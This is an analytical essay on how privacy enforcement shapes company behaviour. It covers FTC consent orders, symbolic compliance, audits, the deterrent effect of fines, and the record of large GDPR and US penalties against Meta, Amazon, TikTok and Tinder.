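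The book opens with Yahoo, which in 2004 gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. American legislators publicly condemned the company's leaders. Several years later, Yahoo fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, the law had not changed in between, but the company had given its privacy staff more authority and resources. This supports the idea that giving privacy staff more power leads to different decisions, but it also suggests that a scandal can bring about that change without a regulator's order. A privacy team can also win support more easily for resisting a government, as Yahoo did, than for giving up a profitable use of data.

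### Settlements as precedent

An order may also influence companies that never signed it. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Solove and Hartzog observe that more than fifteen years of FTC privacy enforcement had produced hardly any court decisions, because nearly every case had ended in a settlement. Privacy lawyers studied these settlements closely. Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements function as common law, which courts build up case by case.

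In their account, the FTC at first mostly punished companies for broken promises and later added more demanding standards. It turned general phrases about adequate security into requirements specific enough to resemble rules. It also treated some industry practices as a minimum and held companies responsible for certain harms that others had directly caused. A privacy officer can take a rival's settlement to a product meeting and point to the practice that got the rival into trouble. This differs from ordinary general deterrence because the company also learns from the settlement what to do instead.

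*FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"* questions whether some fifty separate data security settlements amount to common law. It argues that the FTC's process differs so much from ordinary litigation that the resulting rules probably differ too. In litigation a judge hears both sides and explains the decision, whereas a company facing the FTC may accept a doubtful legal theory because settling is cheaper than fighting.

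Consent orders also have a more practical weakness compared with court precedents. Because they do not come from contested cases, the FTC cannot use them to seek penalties from other companies that knowingly copy a practice an order prohibits. Lawyers may still advise against copying it, and Solove and Hartzog show that lawyers pay attention to these settlements, but this does not mean that companies follow them.

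### What the theory predicts

If supervision works as its supporters say, a company under an order should rarely repeat the kind of violation that led to the order. It should discover problems itself and report them before journalists do. Its privacy staff should be able to delay or stop a launch. Some Twitter employees did cite their company's order to oppose instructions from above. Internal records should include examples of products that the company changed or abandoned after a review.

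If the theory is right, companies under orders should also keep their privacy staff when others cut back. *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities* (2025), by the executive-search firm Spencer Stuart, reports that some organisations are reducing their traditional privacy functions and moving the resources elsewhere. If companies under orders do the same, the legal duty protects privacy staff less than the theory assumes.

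Some of these signs are ambiguous. A company that starts looking for problems will find more of them, so reported incidents may rise in the early years of a successful order. A better measure is the share of known problems that the company found before anyone else did. The number of blocked launches is also hard to interpret, since product teams may stop proposing things they expect the privacy staff to reject.

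Other findings would clearly count against the theory. The most damaging would be if a company repeated its original violation even though its privacy department had grown and its officers had certified compliance throughout. If managers had read and ignored many written warnings, that would show that the reviews had produced documents without giving anyone the power to act on them. A company that quickly returned to its old practices after an order expired would have complied without changing much internally.

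### The objection that an order is only a contract

A company's lawyers try to narrow the order that will bind it. According to IAPP, the FTC wants terms that will survive in court, the company wants to get back to business, and the two may trade away users' privacy to reach a deal. The resulting order may do little more than confirm what the company already does.

Supporters can reply that narrow wording limits the specific prohibitions more than the general duty to run a privacy program. A duty to identify and control risks applies even to products that nobody had thought of when the parties signed, which a list of forbidden practices can miss. The duty's vagueness can also help privacy staff, who can warn colleagues that the FTC might read it broadly. That warning persuades colleagues only as long as they think the agency might go to court to enforce the duty.

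Ayres and Braithwaite also defend negotiated, company-specific rules on their merits. They cite the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that tightening a uniform standard can reduce protection overall. Companies that comply provide more protection, but others decide that the penalties are now cheaper than compliance. A regulator that sets separate terms for each company can demand more from those that can improve cheaply. In Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, however, the law sets a minimum that no company can bargain below. American federal law mostly lacks such a minimum for privacy.

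The alternative to a negotiated order is often a long trial that the FTC could lose. Noah Phillips, a commissioner who voted for the 2019 Facebook settlement, said he was certain it was better than what the agency might have won in court. Two commissioners dissented from a later settlement with the video-call company Zoom because they thought it did too little for consumers. According to the website PogoWasRight, Solove and Hartzog agreed with some of the dissenters' recommendations but still preferred settlements to costly litigation. Dishman (2021), in *Settling Data Protection Law*, also considers FTC settlements vital to data regulation.

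These replies are more convincing about companies' procedures than about their use of data. A company will accept reviews, certificates and a larger privacy staff more readily than a ban on its most profitable use of data. IAPP complains that the orders have favoured such processes over limits on data use. If the disputed practice is the company's main source of income and the order leaves it lawful, the privacy staff can join the discussion but have no legal ground for refusing to allow it.

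## The case that enforcement is absorbed, and the case that it overreaches

Fines and consent orders protect people only if they affect what a company does with data. Some critics think companies usually absorb enforcement by paying the fine, setting up a privacy office and using data much as before. Other critics think regulators already demand too much, and that heavy fines and vague duties cause harm themselves. Both groups object to the paperwork, though they want opposite reforms.

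### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from day-care centres. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Managers at six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more, while the other four centres had no fine. After twelve weeks, the managers withdrew the fine without explanation.

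| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups by parents roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The six centres averaged 6.5 late pickups in the first week of the fine, slightly fewer than before, and the number then rose every week until it passed 17 in the fourth.

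Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that their data cannot show which is right. The first is that parents learned from the fine how lateness would be punished. Their contract did not say what would happen if they came late, so they could imagine something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. The fine suggested that the worst penalty was $2.70. Parents tested this by coming late a little more often, saw that nothing else happened, and still knew this after the fine was removed. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour to be used sparingly, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy.

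The information explanation applies fairly well to companies. A company that has never dealt with a particular data protection authority does not know how severe it is, and may fear a fine close to the ceiling of 4% of turnover. If the authority's first fine is small and it asks for nothing else, the company learns that the authority is mild, so a token fine could be worse than none. The norms explanation applies less to a company than to the people in it. An engineer who hesitates to search customers' messages might hesitate less once the finance department has set money aside for the fine, but the experiment provides no evidence about that.

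The day-care fine was also easier to treat as a price than a privacy fine is. Parents were certain to be caught, knew the amount, and could be late again the next day for the same fine. An authority enforcing the GDPR can order a company to stop, and it counts earlier infringements against the company when setting the next fine. California's law publishes a maximum for each violation, which makes its fines more like prices than the GDPR's are.

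Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have made the parents arrive on time. Their result may also not be robust, because when researchers later described the same situation in online surveys, respondents said a fine would make them late less often. The experiment is a good reason to avoid small, predictable fines, but it provides little evidence about fines large and likely enough to meet Becker's condition.

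### How a legal duty turns into a symbol

Companies can also absorb a law without paying anything. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea by studying employment discrimination, and the law professor Ari Waldman later applied it to privacy. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman 2020) sets out Edelman's argument. She wanted to know why so much workplace inequality remained fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers.

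The act did not define discrimination, so personnel managers and company lawyers had to work out what it required. They saw their job as protecting the employer from lawsuits. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, appointed diversity officers and set up complaints procedures, and professionals in other companies copied them. Some of these measures helped, but a company could also have a policy it never enforced, or a review board that rejected every complaint.

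Over time, companies came to apply the law through these procedures. Employees took grievances to the diversity officer rather than to a court, and company staff decided what counted as discrimination. Courts then came to rely on the procedures too. Judges at first only mentioned that an employer had them, later treated them as evidence of compliance, and in some cases accepted their existence as enough. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave an employer a defence to some harassment claims if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures.

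Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes from inside the organisations it is supposed to control. It goes further than paper compliance by a single company, because if regulators and judges accept the paperwork as what the law requires, a company that does nothing else is no longer breaking the law.

Privacy law has the vague standards and procedural rules that Edelman thought made this likely. The GDPR requires "unambiguous" consent for ordinary data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data such as health records, and Waldman argues that neither the regulation nor the official guidance makes the difference clear. The FTC has faulted companies for failing to give "adequate" notice without defining the word. The procedural duties, such as keeping records and carrying out impact assessments, are much easier to understand and document.

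### What Waldman found inside technology companies

Waldman attended industry conferences and training webinars, surveyed firms that sell compliance software, and interviewed lawyers, privacy staff and engineers. The interviews with engineers and others involved in design took twenty months.

Under the GDPR, companies have to judge the risk that their use of data poses to the people concerned. The lawyers and privacy staff who spoke to Waldman knew this. But a deputy general counsel in Silicon Valley said that many of the programs he had seen dealt more with risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and having to testify before Congress. The two kinds of risk often overlap, since a leak of medical records hurts both patients and the company. They differ when a company uses data in a way that customers would dislike but are unlikely ever to discover. A program focused on risks to the company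 would rate that use as low risk.

Former engineers described privacy review as a formality. One remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Three interviewees got the impression that the privacy team did not really want to get in the way. Software firms sell templates and automated records that make the formalities easier to complete. The International Association of Privacy Professionals listed 51 such vendors in 2017 and 192 a year later.

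These accounts could be accurate even though they seem to contradict Bamberger and Mulligan, who described privacy officers with large staffs and access to the board. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) started from their work and looked at the engineers who build the products. Privacy officers talked about earning customers' trust, while many engineers saw privacy as giving users choices, made decisions case by case, and put speed first. A privacy officer can shape company policy and still have little influence over the design of a particular product.

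The interviews have weaknesses too. The most critical quotations come from a few former employees who spoke anonymously, and an engineer may never hear about a project that the privacy team stopped early. Waldman did not measure what companies collected or shared before and after they set up their programs, so the evidence shows how staff experienced compliance rather than what happened to the data. Waldman also acknowledges that many privacy professionals fight hard for users, and that fear of a large fine can persuade executives to take them seriously.

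Waldman's later work is more pessimistic. According to ZDNET's review, *Industry Unbound* argues that companies go through the whole process of legal compliance without changing how they profit from personal data. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman adds that people who repeatedly fill in impact assessments and internal audits come to think that privacy law means filling in documents.

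The legal scholar Filippo Lancieri puts more weight on strategy than on habit. Companies can deliberately undermine the law because they know far more about their use of data than customers or regulators do, and many have enough market power that dissatisfied customers have no good alternative. Clearer guidance should help if well-meaning staff have mistaken the forms for compliance, but not if companies are exploiting what outsiders cannot see. In that case, regulators need to inspect the systems themselves.

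### Audits as a source of comfort

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, has long doubted that outside audits reliably expose programs that exist only on paper. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and argues that audits often cannot deliver what people expect of them. Auditors can rarely examine all of an organisation's work, so they examine the organisation's own system for checking it. Readers of the report feel reassured that somebody has looked, but they learn little about the work.

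Two clean audit reports with the same wording can deserve different levels of trust, depending on how often each auditor misses problems. Suppose half of all companies handle data badly. A thorough auditor finds fault with 80% of the bad companies and, by mistake, with 5% of the good ones, so a company that gets a clean report has about a 17% chance of being bad. Another auditor only reads policies, and finds fault with 10% of the bad companies and 5% of the good ones. A company that gets a clean report from this auditor still has about a 49% chance of being bad, almost the same as before the audit.

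Power also argued that audits can harm the organisations they examine by imposing their own values on them. If an engineer decides not to collect customers' dates of birth, there may be no record for an auditor to credit, whereas a meeting that ends with the company collecting them produces minutes, a risk score and a signature. A company that wants a good report therefore has a reason to hold more meetings. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers critics of the original book with a model in which the audit trail shapes how an organisation works.

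A defender of audits can accept all this and ask for better audits, since the calculation above shows that a clean report from a thorough auditor is quite valuable. Power's argument applies most strongly to the older FTC assessments. Waldman found that the first assessment of Google's privacy program, from 2012, cited Google's own statements as evidence that the program worked.

### Bans, deletion and new duties

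Critics who think companies absorb enforcement want rules that leave less to interpretation. In *Industry Unbound*, according to ZDNET's review, Waldman calls for unequivocal bans where vague wording lets businesses comply without really changing what they do. A company required to assess the risks of using location data for advertising can write a long assessment and carry on as before. If the law banned that use, the assessment would be no defence, and an inspector would only have to establish whether the company had used the data that way.

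An authority can make a company erase data it collected unlawfully, and may also order it to destroy any algorithm built with that data, which is called model deletion. In Becker's terms, deletion lowers the gain from a violation, so the fine can be smaller. It also stops the company from keeping its advantage after paying the fine.

Some of these critics would change the business model itself, for instance by banning advertising based on people's behaviour. Waldman's 2020 proposals relied more on the courts. One would make companies liable for products with poor privacy protection, much as manufacturers are liable for dangerous designs. Another would make companies that collect data owe their users duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, like those of a doctor or a lawyer.

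The proposed new duties are less precise than the bans. "Loyalty" and "reasonable care" are at least as vague as "adequate notice", and company lawyers would be the first to interpret them. Waldman expects litigation to clarify what these terms mean. But in Edelman's account, courts came to accept employers' procedures in place of equal treatment, and judges could likewise accept a company's loyalty policy in place of loyalty.

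Companies can get around a ban by moving to a similar practice that the text does not mention, as the clause on old phone numbers in Facebook's 2019 order would allow. A ban broad enough to prevent that may also stop uses that people value. Companies can use location records to build advertising profiles, but banks can also use them to detect stolen cards.

### Vague duties and unequal costs

That last concern is central to the opposite criticism. Gilman and Wagman (2023), both former FTC staff, reviewed the legal and economic research on privacy and found that many new initiatives seemed to lack economic foundations and oversimplify the design of institutions. They stress that privacy policy involves trade-offs. A limit on data use may protect people from misuse but also make a free service less profitable or fraud harder to detect. Regulators who consider only the protection will go too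 far. Some weighing is necessary because even a right has to have limits and regulators have to choose which violations to pursue, though those who see data protection as a fundamental right reject this approach.

In *EU Data Privacy Fines Are Getting Steep*, an opinion piece for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, O'Sullivan (2019) objected that the GDPR covers so many uses of data that it regulates "basically everything". Because its duties are vague, companies spend millions on compliance whether or not their data practices improve. On this reasoning, a manager who cannot tell what the law requires will buy whatever is easiest to show an inspector, usually a document.

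Regulators can reduce vagueness by publishing guidance. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar whom Waldman cites, argues that the GDPR was meant to work this way, with broad terms becoming clearer as official interpretations build up. *Are data protection fines effective?* (Linkomies, 2025) reports that Monika Krasińska, a director at Poland's data protection authority, similarly blames regulators' inability to apply the rules in practice rather than the rules themselves. If Kaminski and Krasińska are right, narrowing the law would not help much. But guidance takes time, and companies have to make decisions before it arrives.

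Compliance also costs small firms proportionately more. Suppose any company needs to spend at least €200,000 a year on a privacy lawyer, software and record-keeping. That is 10% of turnover for a firm with a turnover of €2 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could spend a hundred times as much and use only 0.02%. O'Sullivan joked that the GDPR had become the "Google Data Protection Regulation", and cited a virtual dice-rolling website that blocked European visitors just before the law took effect. One website is weak evidence about competition, but economists have since measured competition directly.

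Record-keeping duties fall on every firm that holds data, whereas a ban on selling location records costs nothing to a firm that never sold any. Small firms might do better under a few strict bans than under many flexible duties, although critics who say enforcement overreaches seldom ask for bans.

### Does punishment teach companies to hide?

In July 2019 Britain's data protection authority announced plans to fine British Airways £183 million and Marriott £99 million over data breaches. Marriott had reported its breach, and British Airways' chief executive said the airline had worked closely with the authority. O'Sullivan concluded that companies gained nothing by cooperating and that some would start keeping breaches secret.

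Suppose a company finds a breach that nobody outside knows about. If it reports the breach, it expects a fine of €50 million. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance the authority will find out. Leaving other costs aside, silence is cheaper on average unless the fine for a hidden breach would be more than €250 million.

Doubling both fines would leave that ratio unchanged. Heavier fines give the company more reason to report if the penalty for hiding is already more than five times higher, but increase what it saves by not reporting if the penalty is lower than that. The argument therefore depends more on how differently regulators treat companies that come forward than on how heavy fines are. The GDPR requires authorities to consider how they learned of an infringement and whether the company reported it. They have less room to favour companies that report as fines for reported breaches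 approach the legal maximum, because the fine for a hidden breach cannot then be five times higher.

The evidence for concealment was weak in 2019. O'Sullivan cites figures from the law firm DLA Piper of about 59,000 data breaches and only 91 cases in which European authorities had acted, or roughly one for every 650 breaches. At that rate, a company had little to fear from reporting a breach. The British authority also cut its two fines in 2020, to £20 million for British Airways and £18.4 million for Marriott, but a company deciding in the autumn of 2019 knew only the larger figures. The harder problem is that successful concealment does not appear in the statistics, so nobody can say how common it is.

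Another criticism is that authorities fine companies without showing that anyone was harmed. O'Sullivan complained that the British authority did not say what had happened to the customers whose data were exposed, and suspected that regulators saw fines as "free money". The small sums collected make this suspicion less plausible. By August 2025, Ireland had imposed more than €4 billion in fines on large technology companies and received €20 million, according to Linkomies.

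The question of harm is more serious. If a security failure exposed a million people's records and no criminal found them, the company was lucky rather than careful. A regulator that punished only proven harm would let it off and fine an equally careless company whose customers were less fortunate. It would also punish very few companies, since people can seldom trace a fraud to a particular leak. But where no harm has appeared, the size of the fine depends heavily on the regulator's judgment, so companies have good reason to ask the regulator to explain the figure.

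### Rewriting a settled bargain

Companies also object when a regulator tries to change terms they have already accepted. Meta and X have both fought the FTC over the terms of their orders. In a filing against the FTC's attempt to rewrite the 2019 Facebook order, Meta (2024) argued that the agency could not change the order without the company's consent. Meta added that the settlement had given the FTC more than it could have won through litigation, and that companies will settle only if orders are final. It also called the proposed new terms impermissibly vague.

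The argument about finality has some force, because a company that expects the agency to seek harsher terms later will offer less at the start or go to trial. Meta made a similar point about openness. It said that it had itself disclosed the coding errors the FTC was using against it, and that the agency had mistaken gaps in Meta's privacy program for proof that the program did not work. If every gap an assessor reports becomes a reason for harsher terms, companies will want assessors who report fewer gaps.

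These are a litigant's arguments, and an order that could never change would also have drawbacks. The 2019 order lasts twenty years, and nobody negotiating it could foresee every product Meta would sell in 2039. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency reopen its orders when circumstances or the public interest require it. Meta argued that this power does not extend to consent orders, and that coding errors were foreseeable and so not a change in circumstances. If foreseeable failures can never justify new terms, the company benefits from keeping the old ones even when they have not worked, though the FTC could still seek penalties for a violation.

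As a compromise, the order could state the grounds for reopening it. The company could then take them into account when it signs, and the agency could respond to failure without appearing to go back on its word. Companies would probably demand something in return, such as a shorter term.

### Agreement on paperwork, disagreement on power

Waldman and O'Sullivan have little in common politically, but both describe companies that spend heavily on compliance without necessarily handling data any better. Both blame vague law, which Waldman says lets companies decide that very little is required of them and O'Sullivan says lets regulators require almost anything. Both problems can occur under the same law. A large company has lawyers who can defend a narrow reading of its duties, while a small one without a legal department may assume the worst and buy more paperwork than it needs.

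Precise rules would answer both sides' complaints about vagueness but would not end their disagreement. A ban on advertising based on people's behaviour is very precise, and those who worry about overreach would oppose it more strongly than any record-keeping duty. They would rather limit enforcement to demonstrated harm and broken promises. Those who think companies absorb enforcement would reply that the FTC did roughly this in its early privacy cases, and that companies responded by promising less.

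The same episode can support opposing views of enforcement. In 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to train an AI model on posts that adults had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Linkomies reports that the commission asked Meta to pause, that Meta made improvements, and that German courts later allowed the training without explicit consent. Those who think companies absorb enforcement could point out that Meta still got to use the data, while those who think regulators overreach could say that the commission delayed training the courts later found lawful. Supporters of supervision could respond that Meta changed its plans before launch and without a fine.

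Evidence about how much data companies collect would be more decisive. If they collect less after enforcement than before, the strong version of the absorption argument is wrong, and the dispute with critics of overreach is then about whether the gain in privacy was worth what customers and smaller competitors lost.

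## How large, how likely and how often paid: the record of fines

In theory, a penalty deters a company from breaking the law if it exceeds what the company would gain, even after it is discounted for the chance of escaping it and the delay before payment. The table lists eight of the largest privacy penalties in Europe and the United States.

| Penalty | Conduct | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Years from first conduct to decision | Appeal |
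|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico court, Meta, October 2026 | Misleading statements about data and content | $25 billion | 12.4% | 16 | Meta says it will appeal |
| FTC, Facebook, July 2019 | Breaches of an earlier order | $5 billion | 9% | About 7 | None (settlement) |
| Texas, Meta, July 2024 | Face recognition without consent | $1.4 billion | 1% | 13 | None (settlement) |
| Texas, Google, May 2025 | Location, browsing and biometric data | $1.375 billion | 0.4% | At least 10 | None (settlement) |
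| Ireland, Meta, May 2023 | Sending Europeans' data to the United States | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 3 | Meta appealed; unpaid in August 2025 |
| Italy, Meta, November 2026 | Using photos on people's phones without consent | €805 million | 0.47% | 3 | Still open to appeal when announced |
| Luxembourg, Amazon, July 2021 | Targeted advertising without a valid legal basis | €746 million | 0.2% | 3 | Lower court upheld it in March 2025 |
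| Ireland, TikTok, May 2025 | Sending Europeans' data to China | €530 million | 0.4% | 5 | TikTok appealed; unpaid in August 2025 |

Each share is the penalty as a percentage of the whole group's revenue in the previous year, except for Italy's fine, where the regulator gave the percentage. TikTok's share is based on press reports of revenue because its parent company, ByteDance, is private. The years depend on the starting date chosen. Ireland counted Meta's violation from July 2020, when the EU's highest court struck down the main legal arrangement for sending data to the United States, but the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems had first complained about the transfers in 2013.

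### Revenue is a poor guide to the gain

None of the European fines in the table reaches a third of the GDPR's 4% ceiling. The €1.2 billion fine on Meta comes closest. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had not wanted to impose it, and its draft decision only ordered Meta to suspend the data transfers. Other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board told the commission to start its calculation between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. The final fine was a little over a quarter of that maximum.

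Meta had far more than €1.2 billion at stake. It had warned investors that without a legal way to transfer data it would probably have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. Its finance chief said that Facebook users in the EU brought in about 10% of its advertising revenue. That share was worth roughly $11 billion in 2022. A company facing that choice would keep transferring data even if it were certain to be fined €1.2 billion. The order to stop the transfers was a more serious threat than the fine, but the European Commission approved a new arrangement with the United States in July 2023, before the deadline, and the transfers continued.

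Italy's €805 million fine against Meta may come closer to meeting the deterrence condition. It concerns a Facebook feature that suggests photos and videos from a phone's gallery for the user to post. The feature had been available since 2023, according to Sky TG24's *Garante* (2026). Business Standard's *Italy fines Meta €805 million over unauthorised access to users' photos* (2026) reports that the Italian authority found Meta had accessed the pictures and related data on Android phones without consent or adequate information. About 20 million people were affected, so the fine comes to about €40 each. Outsiders cannot tell what the feature earned, but it is a small part of Facebook, so the fine could well exceed what Meta gained from it.

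Meta also has 60 days to ask for separate, specific consent and must keep the feature off by default. That order will probably matter more to users than the fine, since most people leave default settings alone. But Meta had already launched a related feature in 2026 that allows it to process gallery pictures in the cloud, and the authority has reserved the right to investigate it separately. The authority also took into account that it had fined Facebook €1 million in 2019 over Cambridge Analytica. That fine did not prevent a later violation, though a fine of €1 million is a weak test of whether fines work.

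Italy's role is unusual because Meta's lead authority is Irish. The likely explanation is that reading information from someone's device comes under a separate EU directive. The one-stop shop does not apply to that directive, so a national authority can act without waiting for a draft decision from the Irish authority. France's CNIL has used the same route to fine Google over cookies.

Most fines look trivial compared with company revenue. Meta took in $64.6 billion, or about $700 million a day, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Italy's fine equals a little more than one day of that revenue, and New Mexico's award equals about five weeks. These comparisons show whether a company can afford a penalty, but not whether the violation was profitable, and authorities rarely publish an estimate of the profit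 from a particular practice.

### How New Mexico reached $25 billion

New Mexico sued Meta in 2021. On September 25, 2026, a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders had been misleading, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). The statements dated from 2010 to 2021 and covered misinformation, hate speech and equal enforcement of Facebook's rules as well as personal data, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). The $25 billion Meta was ordered to pay is therefore not purely a privacy penalty.

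The jury counted 43,899,720 wilful violations of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and five of a separate ban on unconscionable ones. The first figure far exceeds New Mexico's population of about 2.1 million because the jury counted each misleading statement once for every Facebook user or resident in its audience, which produced an average of about 1.7 million violations per statement. The state did not have to identify these people individually. In the Honda case, California's agency had counted 153 consumers. The way a state counts violations can affect the total penalty far more than the amount it charges for each.

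Judge Francis Mathew found that the law warranted the maximum of $5,000 for every violation, almost $219.5 billion in all, and then reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta proposed $3.45 billion, or about $79 per violation, and the state requested $35 billion to $40 billion, or about $800 to $910 per violation.

Mathew described a "coherent strategy designed to mislead the public", according to CNN's *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion in New Mexico case* (2026). He found that Facebook continued to make promises that its own employees had warned it could not keep. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, it promised to tell users when apps misused their data. Hendricks reports that it did so for only two apps out of thousands. Hendricks also reports that apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans.

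Meta says it will appeal and expects to win. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". Daryl Lim, a law professor at Penn State, told reporters that, because of how New Mexico's law is written, a court could not necessarily overturn the penalty just because it was large.

An appeal could change both the amount Meta owes and any duties imposed on it. The judgment grows by about $10.3 million a day, so Meta would owe around $40 billion if it lost the appeal after four years. Mathew has not yet decided whether to impose an independent monitor or other restrictions, so for now Meta owes money for past deception but does not have to change how it handles data.

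### The privacy money in the multistate settlement

Two months before the New Mexico award, most other states had settled with Meta for far less. On August 26, 2026, Meta (2026) announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, mainly over claims that Facebook and Instagram harm teenagers. Meta agreed to limit children's daily use, stop notifications during school hours and strengthen parental controls, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

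Kint (2026) points out in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* that the agreement also settled the states' claims over Cambridge Analytica for $459,293,017.80. An exhibit divides the money among 46 states and two territories. The Straits Times mentions only six states, probably because few of the 46 had filed their own lawsuits.

News reports give two totals for the whole settlement, both upper limits. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories. China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) gives $18 billion over a decade, and CNN also uses $18 billion. The likeliest explanation for the gap is that some of Meta's money goes elsewhere, since the smaller figure is what the states and territories would receive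 and the larger is what Meta would pay. The privacy claims don't explain the gap, because The Straits Times includes them in the $17.1 billion, and adding them on top would bring the total to only about $17.6 billion.

Spreading the payments over ten years also makes the settlement cheaper for Meta. Ten equal year-end payments totaling $18 billion would be worth about $12 billion today at a discount rate of 8%. Meta's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 include a charge of $9.89 billion for the agreement.

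Only 2.7% of the $17.1 billion is for the Cambridge Analytica claims. The privacy share is somewhat higher, because the states had also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, but the reported figures do not separate out that part. *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* (Hong, 2026) ranks the whole sum against other technology companies' privacy settlements, which is misleading because it treats all of it as a privacy penalty.

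New Mexico's $25 billion award is 54 times the amount that the 46 states and two territories will share. If New Mexico had joined them and they had divided the money by population, it would have received roughly $3 million. Even if an appeal court cut the award by 99%, New Mexico would still receive more than that. The comparison is imperfect because New Mexico's case covered more than Cambridge Analytica, but it suggests that how much a company pays for the same scandal depends heavily on which states settle and which go to trial.

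Meta also gained from settling, because the states gave up their claims over Cambridge Analytica, including future claims based on facts not yet known. New Mexico did not join, so Kint, a critic of the deal, goes too far in describing Meta as now effectively immune. But a company that can buy a release from unknown claims has less to fear from facts that emerge later.

The costs of the scandal have nonetheless added up. Besides the FTC's $5 billion penalty, Kint lists $100 million paid to the Securities and Exchange Commission over misleading disclosures to investors and $725 million to settle a class action by users. The states' $459 million brings the total to about $6.3 billion. New Mexico's award alone is four times as much. A manager who considers only one regulator's maximum penalty will underestimate what a large scandal can cost, though most scandals attract much less attention.

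### How likely is a fine?

By late 2023, European authorities had imposed about 6,680 fines under the GDPR, worth around €4.2 billion, according to the European Commission. That is about 1,200 a year. The EU has roughly 30 million businesses, so about one in 25,000 was fined each year, assuming none received two fines.

The 30 million businesses are a very weak denominator, because most are tiny and many hold little more than a list of customers. Authorities also fine public bodies, landlords and private individuals, which the count leaves out. Most importantly, deterrence depends on the chance that a company that breaks the law will be fined, and nobody knows how many companies break it. If one business in ten committed a violation serious enough to deserve a fine each year, a violator's chance of being fined would be about one in 2,500, but if only one in a thousand did, it would be about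 one in 25.

Authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, or about 80 for every fine. But one complaint may concern many people, several may concern the same company, and many have no legal basis. Authorities also settle some complaints without a formal decision. Someone who complains therefore has a better chance of getting a result than the ratio suggests, while a company is less likely to be fined if nobody notices its misuse of data.

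The average is almost meaningless for the largest companies. Between September 2021 and December 2024, Ireland's commission fined Meta's companies nine times, for a total of about €2.85 billion. Meta could hardly have expected to escape attention. Its repeated fines are some evidence against the view that a high chance of punishment is enough to deter violations, though each fine concerned a different practice and several were for conduct that predated the first fine.

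The total value of fines, like the attention they get, is concentrated on a few companies. Meta and Amazon accounted for about €3.25 billion of the €4.2 billion in fines by late 2023. The remaining fines averaged around €140,000, which is serious for a small clinic but minor for a bank. A medium-sized company that reads about billion-euro fines may greatly overestimate its own risk and be more careful than the odds justify, at least until its managers learn how rare large fines are.

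### Years of waiting, and very little money

On November 13, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the operator of the dating app Tinder €11 million, in an inquiry it had opened in January 2020. Tinder's "Download My Data" tool left out some kinds of personal data without telling users and only summarised others. Rijo (2026), in *Ireland's DPC fines Tinder operator €11m over incomplete data downloads*, reports that tens of thousands of people used the tool during the period examined, and that none of the commission's three current heads was in office when the inquiry began.

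The finding concerns only the duty to give people a copy of their data, so the case does not seem to have needed almost seven years. At a discount rate of 8%, an €11 million fine after that long was worth about €6.5 million when the inquiry began. Tinder's parent company, Match Group, plans to appeal, which would reduce that value further. The operator must also comply within three months, an order that would have helped users more in 2020.

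A company does not have to pay an Irish fine as soon as the commission announces it, because it has 28 days to appeal. If it appeals, it does not have to pay until the court has decided. If it does not appeal, the commission asks a court to confirm the fine. By August 2025 the commission had collected €20 million, about 0.5% of the total it had imposed. That sum could not have included the €1.2 billion fine on Meta or the €530 million fine on TikTok.

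This figure is low because companies are using their right to appeal, not because they are defying the law, and Ireland may eventually collect most of the money. The delay still benefits the companies. If no interest accrues, five years of litigation reduce the cost of a €1.2 billion fine to about €820 million in today's money, a saving that could cover large legal fees.

An appeal can also reduce the fine itself. In 2020 a court in Bonn cut a German fine on the telecoms company 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000. Amazon's first appeal failed when Luxembourg's administrative tribunal upheld its entire fine in March 2025, nearly four years after the authority imposed it. A company estimating its expected fine should therefore use the amount it is likely to pay in the end. But headlines report the original fine, and managers at other companies may remember that figure.

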